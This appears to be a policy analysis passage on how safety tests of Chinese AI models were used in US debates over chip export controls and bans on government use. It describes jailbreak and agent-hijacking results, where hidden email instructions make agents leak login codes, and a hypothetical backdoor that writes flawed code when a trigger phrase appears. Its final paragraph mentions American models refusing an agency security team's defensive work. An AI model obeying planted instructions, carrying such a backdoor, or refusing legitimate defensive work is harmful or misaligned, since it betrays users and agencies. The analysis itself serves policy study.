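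The closest link between the biology test and chips is in Clark's written answers of September 2025. Representative Haley Stevens had asked what Congress should do to get foreign models tested for safety before they spread. Clark repeated that R1-0528 had refused few of the biological weaponization questions. In the next paragraph, he wrote that Congress should "prevent DeepSeek from accessing the infrastructure it needs to surpass U.S. AI developers".

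Clark's reasons for withholding chips were about competition, although anyone reading the two paragraphs together would probably conclude that it was a remedy for the models' failure to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek had reportedly failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips, and its founder had said that the company had a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. Clark added that DeepSeek had released no major model since R1, although V3.1 had come out in August. He answered Stevens's question only after making these points, by recommending that CAISI test foreign models.

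In December 2025, Anthropic again argued for chip controls separately from its criticism of Chinese labs' safety practices. In *Statement for the Record*, Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also urged the administration not to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. He complained that Chinese labs publish little about preventing misuse, but he used this to support a separate proposal for a voluntary "trusted AI" standard among allied countries. He expected the standard to make buyers prefer American models.

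### The Select Committee's report of April 2025

The House Select Committee on the CCP published its report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025, when Cisco's test and Anthropic's first statements were already public. The report made almost no use of either and relied instead on complaints about data, censorship, copied technology and chips.

The committee cites Cisco's blog post once, in an endnote to its claim that DeepSeek sends data to China. Cisco tested jailbreaks, so its results can't support that claim, but the committee also cites DeepSeek's privacy policy in the same note, and the policy does support it. The committee also contrasts DeepSeek with American companies that "impose safeguards to limit genuinely harmful content". For this it cites Google's and OpenAI's own pages about content settings, but no tests of any model.

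The chip finding relies on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. Half were H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until the day before the committee published the finding. Another 10,000 were H800s, which were legal to export until October 2023, and 10,000 were older A100s. The remaining 10,000 were H100s, which the controls had covered since the chip's release, so DeepSeek could have obtained them only through smuggling or a front company abroad. The estimate therefore supports widening the controls at least as much as catching smugglers.

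The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended controls on the H20 chip and on more chipmaking equipment, limits on renting American chips remotely, rewards for whistleblowers, and location checks on exported chips. It also wanted the export bureau to define dangerous models partly by what they can do, for example "capable of assisting in the creation of weapons". Safety tests could help officials apply such a definition, but the tests would have to measure a model's knowledge and skill. Counting the questions it refuses would be of little use.

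### Distilled models and lost safeguards

In 2026 American companies linked export controls to safety in a new way, through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February, says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and gives bioweapons as one example of the danger. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Chinese company MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges.

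Anthropic's claim may well be true of some distilled models, but distillation doesn't inevitably remove safeguards. The copying lab collects Claude's answers to the questions it cares about, such as coding problems, and trains its own model on them. Those answers seldom include refusals, and the new model doesn't inherit the filters on Anthropic's servers. But the lab can still train the model to refuse harmful requests afterwards, and Chinese labs differ in how much they do so. In Concordia AI's tests, MiniMax's reasoning model refused almost none of the harmful biology questions, while newer models from Alibaba and Moonshot refused often.

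SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic also said distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, could undermine the intent of the chip controls. If so, the controls delay Chinese models less than their supporters hope. The direct remedy is to stop the labs that copy American models from using them, and Anthropic had already barred majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. Supporters of the controls could still reply that a lab needs chips to train on the answers it has copied.

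Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, told the Select Committee about distillation in April 2026. He treated it as theft, and his account of it doesn't mention lost safeguards. He also argued that distillation may explain why Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones, since independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. A steady shortage of chips could also produce the same pattern.

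### What fewer chips would do about weak refusals

Weak refusals are a reason to limit chips only if the limits would reduce the number of dangerous open-weight models or delay their release. R1 has already been released, so the argument depends on whether the controls would delay a successor capable enough to be dangerous.

Amodei's figures allow a rough estimate of that delay. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls fourfold a year, a lab with a quarter of its rival's computing power reaches it one year later, and a lab with half reaches it six months later. If both labs also double their computing power every year, each lab's effective computing power grows eightfold a year (4 × 2), and the lab with a quarter is only eight months behind, because 8^(2/3) = 4.

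This matches the fourfold disadvantage that Clark cited and the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for V4 Pro. The match may be a coincidence, since the calculation ignores talent, distillation and much else. But the calculation shows that a constant gap can arise without copying. On the same assumptions, the US would lead by two years only if China had one sixty-fourth of the American computing power.

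Chip controls probably delay Chinese models. Whether the delay makes anyone safer depends on how close those models are to giving an attacker real help, what defenders do with the extra months, and whether someone else releases an equally capable open-weight model in the meantime. Anthropic's tests of knowledge about pandemic pathogens, in which Claude Sonnet 4 far outscored R1-0528, bear on the first of these. If Chinese models trail American ones by eight months in biology as well, an open-weight model matching Sonnet 4's May 2025 score was due in early 2026. Tighter controls might have postponed it, which is a serious argument for them.

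The refusal count adds little to the argument for export controls. Because users can remove refusals from an open-weight model, the case for limiting DeepSeek's chips would be nearly the same if R1-0528 had refused every question. The count may be evidence about the developer, since a company that puts little work into refusals might also be less likely to hold back a dangerous model. But a developer's approach to safety can change quickly, as Z.ai showed when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on safety.

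### Objections and replies

Nvidia mainly objects that each chip it can't sell in China becomes a sale for Huawei, giving Huawei more money and customers to help it catch up. When Schneider raised this objection, Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he thought the period that mattered would end by 2030 at the latest.

Production estimates support him on the timing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, former National Security Council official Feith (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the US figure of 6.89 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been less consistent about how far behind China is. He told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race and soon afterwards said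 it was "nanoseconds behind", according to testimony published by the think tank FDD (2026).

Other critics point out that DeepSeek built R1 despite the controls. In April 2025, Adam Thierer told a House subcommittee that China had caught up (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, 2025). Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to a "Cold War" over AI because people find ways to do things "differently, cheaper, and better" (quoted in NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*).

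Amodei answered that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Smuggling now appears to have been much larger than he expected. Feith cites an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. At Anthropic's figure of $40 million for 1,700 H100s, or roughly $23,500 each, the median would be worth about $15.5 billion, though newer chips cost less for the same computing power, which would lower the sum.

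Feith concludes that the government should enforce the controls better, and he takes Chinese complaints about chip shortages as a sign that the controls are working. DeepSeek's founder made such a complaint in July 2024, before the release of R1. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes him as saying that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese executives have an interest in getting the bans lifted, though they would gain little by exaggerating a weakness to their own investors.

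A more basic objection to citing low refusal rates as a reason for chip controls is that teaching a model to refuse takes little computing power compared with training it. DeepSeek applied its safety grades only near the end of R1's training and could have done much more with the chips it had. A chip shortage might even weaken safety, because DeepSeek's filter relies on a second large model, which uses computing power every time it runs. The objection doesn't apply to Amodei's argument, because he doesn't claim that chip controls would make Chinese models refuse more.

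If poor safety training is the problem, the US could instead share its methods with Chinese developers and seek common standards. Amodei told Schneider that this was worth trying, but he was sceptical. As he understood it, an American delegation had found little interest in China. He thought treaties or shared goals might make things "10% safer", and that only compelling evidence of a threat to every country would achieve more. The risk framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai staff published in 2026 suggests that interest among Chinese developers has grown, though it doesn't commit their government to anything. Cooperation and chip controls are compatible in principle, and Amodei hoped to negotiate from a position of strength.

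### The decisions on the H20 and later chips

On 15 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Nvidia expected this to cost it $5.5 billion, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. The administration reversed the decision three months later, in the same month that its AI Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries. Anthropic welcomed much of the plan in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* and said that strict export controls were still needed.

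The table sets the main decisions described by Feith beside safety results that were public by then.

| Date | Decision | A recent safety result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocks exports of the H20 | R1 answered most questions about biological weaponization (Anthropic, March) |
| July 2025 | Allows exports of the H20 | R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 such questions (Anthropic, June) |
| December 2025 | Allows exports of the H200 | R1-0528 responded to 94% of jailbroken malicious requests (CAISI, September) |
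| May 2026 | States that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips | No safeguard results in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (May) |

The Commerce Department later set fairly strict licensing rules for the H200, and China had received none of these chips by April 2026. Feith suspects that this had as much to do with Beijing as with the US rules, because some Chinese officials may want the country's labs to depend on Huawei. If he is right, Nvidia's argument is somewhat weaker, because American permission to sell doesn't guarantee that China will buy.

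The guidance of 31 May 2026 addressed a gap the administration had created. A year earlier, it had stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule without replacing it, and Chinese companies could apparently buy Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwells, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

Congress has meanwhile tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. After meeting Amodei in February 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren announced a bill with the Republican Jim Banks to ban sales of certain AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). By June, bills before the Senate proposed to limit exports of the most capable chips, control remote rental of them and require technical measures against smuggling.

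Feith does not link any of the administration's decisions to a safety test, and the timing of those decisions suggests that such tests had little influence. The government twice loosened the controls within three months of a bad test result for DeepSeek. The second result came from the Commerce Department's own testers, and the department later wrote the licensing rules for the H200.

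## How the results were used to argue for bans on government use

Federal and state governments tightened limits on their own use of DeepSeek while the administration was loosening its chip controls. Most of the orders and bills are based on where DeepSeek sends data and who owns the company, and few cite safety tests. The clearest exception is an order from Virginia.

| Date | Measure | What it covers | Basis | Status |
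|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Virginia's Executive Order 46 | State devices, equipment and networks | Data access by China, security flaws, jailbreaks | Adopted |
| 2025 | No DeepSeek on Government Devices bill (S. 765) | DeepSeek's app and its successors | Ownership | Apparently not passed |
| June 2025 | No Adversarial AI bill | All models from foreign adversaries in federal IT systems | Country of origin | Not passed by 19 October 2026 |
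| December 2025 | Federal law | DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems | DeepSeek by name | Passed |
| July 2026 | Homeland Security order | DeepSeek in civilian agencies, including products built on its models | Data flows, Chinese law, app flaws, possible malware | Issued, with exceptions on request |
| September 2026 | Open-source AI bill | Promotes American open models and publicises risks of Chinese ones | Competition and risk | Advancing in Congress |

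### The first state orders and the bills in Congress

NASA and the Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek soon after R1 came out. By mid-February 2025, governors' administrations in Texas, New York and Virginia had done the same, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state devices.

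Virginia's order bars state employees from using DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices, contractors from using it on state equipment, and anyone from using it over the state's wireless networks. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists the reasons, including the Chinese government's possible access to user data and studies that had found security flaws, such as unencrypted data transmission and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Cisco and Enkrypt had published their jailbreak results 11 days before the governor issued the order.

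Unencrypted data and jailbreaks expose the state to different dangers. When an app sends data unencrypted, a stranger on the same network can read what a civil servant typed. A jailbreak works only for a user who is trying to get a harmful answer, so on a civil servant's laptop that user would have to be the civil servant. A rule blocking the app on government networks also affects visitors, but a visitor who wants a jailbroken answer can switch to mobile data.

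The No DeepSeek on Government Devices bill has a narrower target and, of all these measures, best fits the complaint about data. The Senate version, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, covers the DeepSeek app and any successor app or service from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The president's budget office would have 60 days after enactment to write rules for removing them from executive agencies. An agency could probably keep running DeepSeek's weights on its own server, since they don't obviously count as an app or service from High Flyer.

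The No Adversarial AI bill goes much further. Its sponsor, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wants to ban every foreign adversary's models from federal systems. His committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek had already proposed barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*.

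The open-source AI bill takes a different approach, which The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes as promoting American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Safety tests suit this purpose better than they suit a ban, provided the government also publishes American models' scores. Otherwise, a buyer who learns that a Chinese model failed can't tell whether the American alternative would have passed.

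### The Homeland Security order

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed its order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026 but did not publish it until October, as Nagle (2026) noted in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. DHS used a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Under that law, a federal council takes referrals from inside or outside the government, reviews the evidence on a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The government issued its first order under the law in 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

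Federal civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, unless they get an exception. The same applies to other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives DHS's reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the state wide access to companies' systems. Creating an account reveals personal information, and employees' prompts could reveal sensitive facts about government programs. DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities. Only one reason concerns the models themselves, which DHS says "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The sources Bot Mutiny names from the footnotes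 are DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and a security firm's analysis of the app. None of these is a test of how a model handles harmful requests, jailbreaks or hijacking.

The order covers more than most of these reasons can justify. Suppose an American contractor downloads R1, runs it on a server in Ohio and sells an agency a tool that summarises documents. No prompt goes to China and nobody opens a DeepSeek account or installs the iPhone app, but the agency still has to remove the tool. The only reason that applies is that the model might be compromised. Almost ten months before DHS signed the order, CAISI had found that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey a hijacker. That finding would have been much stronger support for this part of the ban.

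Read literally, the order could also interfere with the government's own testing. CAISI belongs to a civilian department and runs DeepSeek's weights on servers it controls, so it would presumably need an exception to continue. Agencies have 60 days to request one, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides whether an agency's mission or the national interest justifies it. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. Agencies may have received the order in July, but a software vendor whose product includes DeepSeek might not have known that its customers needed to request an exception.

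A ban will be hardest to enforce on third-party products that contain DeepSeek's models. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, says third-party uses are a major challenge to track. An agency can block an app by name, but a model inside a purchased tool may have a new name and no visible connection to DeepSeek.

Moolenaar welcomed the order and called DeepSeek "a dangerous AI model". He cites spying, theft and getting around export controls in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), but doesn't mention jailbreaks or biological weapons.

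### The House report of November 2026

The two House committees that published the November report first investigated private companies. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), published in April, the chairmen said they were investigating because use of Chinese models was growing and Chinese companies were copying American models without authorization. They started with Airbnb and with Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. By July they were concerned that American companies were building Chinese open-weight models into consumer platforms, business software and systems with sensitive information, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

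Their report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. If the government adopted it, a company that writes software for an agency might have to check which model its programmers' coding tool runs on. Other recommendations are to evaluate Chinese models systematically, fund an American open-weight program and require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other AI components in a product. The list would help with the tracking problem that the DHS order creates.

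Four of the report's five findings cover how widely companies use Chinese models, why they choose them, how Chinese developers copied American models and what Beijing gains. Safety comes up mainly in Finding 5, which fills about five of the report's 50 pages. According to its heading, the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable, and the models' behavior and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

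The second claim, that ordinary tests miss the worst behavior, limits how far either side can rely on test results. If that is true, a good result doesn't show that a Chinese model is safe, so GLM-5.2's clean record against public hijacking attacks wouldn't reassure the committees. A bad jailbreak result isn't evidence of hidden behavior either, because a jailbreak exploits a weakness that anyone can see.

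In their foreword, the chairmen cite two test results on the hacking ability of the newest model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. One is NIST's finding that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, which agrees with CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3.

The other result comes from an unnamed "American frontier AI developer", which reported in September that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer is almost certainly Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview and published a study of GLM-5.3. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee leave out the name, which keeps readers from seeing that the result comes from a competitor.

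NIST's result does not confirm the comparison with Mythos Preview. In the government's July tests on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 had the highest score among open-weight models at 32%, while Mythos Preview scored 57%. GLM-5.3 could therefore have taken the open-weight lead with 33%. To match Mythos Preview, it would have had to more than double GLM-5.2's score within about two months. That is possible, since Z.ai had warned that the model was unusually good at such work, but the evidence that it matched Mythos Preview comes from the American developer.

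The chairmen conclude that Chinese models no longer trail the American frontier by a safe six months in areas such as hacking. In their own example the gap is five months, the time they say passed between the decision to hold back Mythos Preview and the September finding. CAISI had already rated GLM-5.2 level with a four-month-old American model on cyber tasks. By both measures, Chinese models still trail, but by less than six months.

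The foreword also describes a recent case of misuse. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to the public reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

If the reports are right, they are better evidence of danger than any jailbreak percentage, but they are poor evidence for a ban on government use. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their computers since February 2025, but that could not stop an attacker from running it on his own computer. Removing a model from American agencies' systems would not have protected the banks either.

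### The September advisory on distillation

The chairmen also drew on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies used resellers to hide their involvement and bought subscriptions in bulk for their developers to share. MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

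The agencies write that DeepSeek used Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, among others, to train R1 and V3, but Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1, and the other two came out later still. These three models could have contributed only to updated versions such as R1-0528 or V3.1, or to other work. The mistake makes it harder to tell how much the original R1 owed to copying, but it doesn't refute the accusation, because the list also includes older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

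The advisory is about theft, and its three immediate recommendations are that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. A ban on government use might be a fair penalty for theft, but it protects an agency only if the copying made the model unsafe to use. The agencies that issued the advisory don't try to show this. Their advice could create a small risk of this kind, because if American companies deliberately worsen some answers and a Chinese lab trains on them, users of the resulting model get worse answers too.

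### Which results a ban can address

A ban on government use stops government employees and contractors from using a model but leaves it available to everyone else. It can therefore reduce only the risks to the government and to people who depend on government systems.

| Result or concern | Who is at risk | What a ban on government use does | Narrower remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | The agency and people in its files | Removes a weak model, but the replacement may be weak too | Test each agent and limit what it can do |
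| Jailbreaks | Victims of malicious users | Little, except for chatbots open to the public | Filters on public systems |
| Answers about biology | The general public | Nothing | Safeguards before release, checks on DNA orders |
| Hacking ability | Anyone with vulnerable software | Nothing | Faster repair of flaws |
| Data sent to China | The agency and people in its files | Stops it for the app and API | Ban only the app and API |
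| Party narratives | Officials who rely on the answers | Removes the source | Keep the model off work about China |
| Hidden behavior | The agency and people in its files | Removes the copies it can find | No reliable test |

Of the test results, those on agent hijacking best support the case for a ban on government use. Suppose an agency's AI agent reads 100,000 emails a week, ten of which contain hidden instructions to pass on a login code. In CAISI's 2025 test of this attack, R1 followed the instructions 37% of the time and the American models 4%. At those rates, the agency would lose nearly four codes a week with R1 and about one every two and a half weeks with an American model. Replacing R1 would greatly reduce the losses, but the agency would still need another safeguard, such as blocking agents from reading login codes.

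The same result does not support a ban on all Chinese models, since GLM-5.2 withstood the public attacks in CAISI's final test. It resisted newly invented attacks less well than the closed American models did, so an agency with determined enemies might still prefer an American model. But the agency could make that choice from the test results alone, without a rule about where models come from.

A ban based on a model's country of origin also allows models that resist attacks poorly. In Cisco's tests of longer conversations, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air resisted attacks far better than France's Mistral Large 2 or Meta's Llama 3.3, but the No Adversarial AI bill would exclude only the Z.ai model. That is the wrong choice for a public chatbot at a benefits office, where a citizen could coax the model into saying something harmful.

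DeepSeek's app and API send user data to servers in China, which is a sound reason to ban them from government work regardless of how the models perform on refusal tests. This reason doesn't apply to self-hosted weights, and a copy on an American cloud host is no worse in this respect than Claude or GPT.

### Testing new models in time

An agency that wants to base its decisions on test results needs them soon after a model is released. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington security think tank, adds a reason to test each new model thoroughly. It argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far they trail American ones, since a model eight months behind the frontier can still be capable enough to harm someone.

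CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release and published it 9 days later. By then, companies could already have built the model into products. If the government instead required a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release, automated tests of refusals, jailbreaks and known hijacking attacks could probably be finished in time, given that Cisco's whole experiment on six models cost less than $50. The private biology questions could be too, if the graders are also AI models.

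Three days is too short for an uplift trial, since the one by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and too short to find out what a skilled attacker could do after retraining the model. A quick assessment could therefore help an agency decide whether to let an agent use a model for now, but the agency would learn much less from it about danger to the public. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released. Testing before release gives defenders more time than any deadline after it, but it depends on the developer's cooperation.

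### The case for banning Chinese models anyway

The best argument for a ban concerns behavior that testers would probably miss, so it doesn't depend on the published test results. A developer could train a model to act normally until it sees a certain phrase, such as the name of a weapons program, and then write code with a subtle flaw. If the phrase appears in one of every 100,000 prompts, a tester who sends 10,000 typical prompts has about a 10% chance of triggering the behavior at least once (1 − 0.99999^10,000), and might not notice the flaw even then. An agency that sends a million prompts a year would trigger it about ten times.

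NIST didn't claim to have found such a backdoor in DeepSeek's models in 2025. An American company could also hide one, but it would have less reason to, and the government could prosecute it. Country of origin is relevant here because of this difference in motive, and the committees try to strengthen that argument with an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. For work where a single planted flaw could be disastrous, such as code for weapons or power grids, excluding Chinese models seems reasonable without proof of a backdoor. The argument is much weaker for a tool that sorts public comments.

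Dependence on Chinese models is a slower danger. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. An agency would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but its software could end up tied to an ageing model with no successor available on acceptable terms. CNAS argues that wide adoption creates such risks even if Beijing takes no action.

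The chairmen's main precedent is Huawei. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the removal still has gaps. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will, "as always", ignore security for a lower upfront cost.

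The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A carrier has to send workers up a tower to replace a radio, while a software company can often switch models by changing the address to which its program sends prompts, then testing and adjusting the results. The chairmen say replacing a model can take months, compared with years for telecom equipment. But they are right that a model is harder to trace, because anyone can copy, modify and rename it. The precedent is therefore a better argument for requiring vendors to disclose which models they use than for banning the models.

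### What a ban would cost

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees concede that the United States has no competitive open-weight model "at the price and performance the market demands". They say they also looked at whether American policy forces companies to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Banning contractors from using Chinese models would leave them with the expensive or proprietary American ones until the proposed American program produces something better.

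A ban on Chinese models is easier on agencies than on startups, because agencies have larger budgets and, for most tasks, can buy closed American models that are better than the Chinese ones. It is harder on an agency that has to keep its data on its own machines, because that agency needs an open-weight model. An agency that chose gpt-oss over Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 would have had a model that scored lower on most of CAISI's benchmarks.

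The alternative is to hold every model to the same standard, whatever its origin. An agency could set a maximum hijacking rate for agents that handle email, require filters on public chatbots and ask each vendor which model its product uses. DeepSeek's R1-0528 would fail a reasonable hijacking standard, and some American models might too. Unlike a ban by nationality, a common standard would give Chinese developers as well as American ones a reason to improve. But the standard would not catch a well-hidden backdoor, so the most sensitive systems would still need a rule about origin.

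Some government work may need a Chinese model. American models could refuse to help an agency's security team during an attack, as happened to Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese model instead. Under the DHS order, the team could not use DeepSeek without written approval from CISA, and the No Adversarial AI bill would extend the ban to every other Chinese model.
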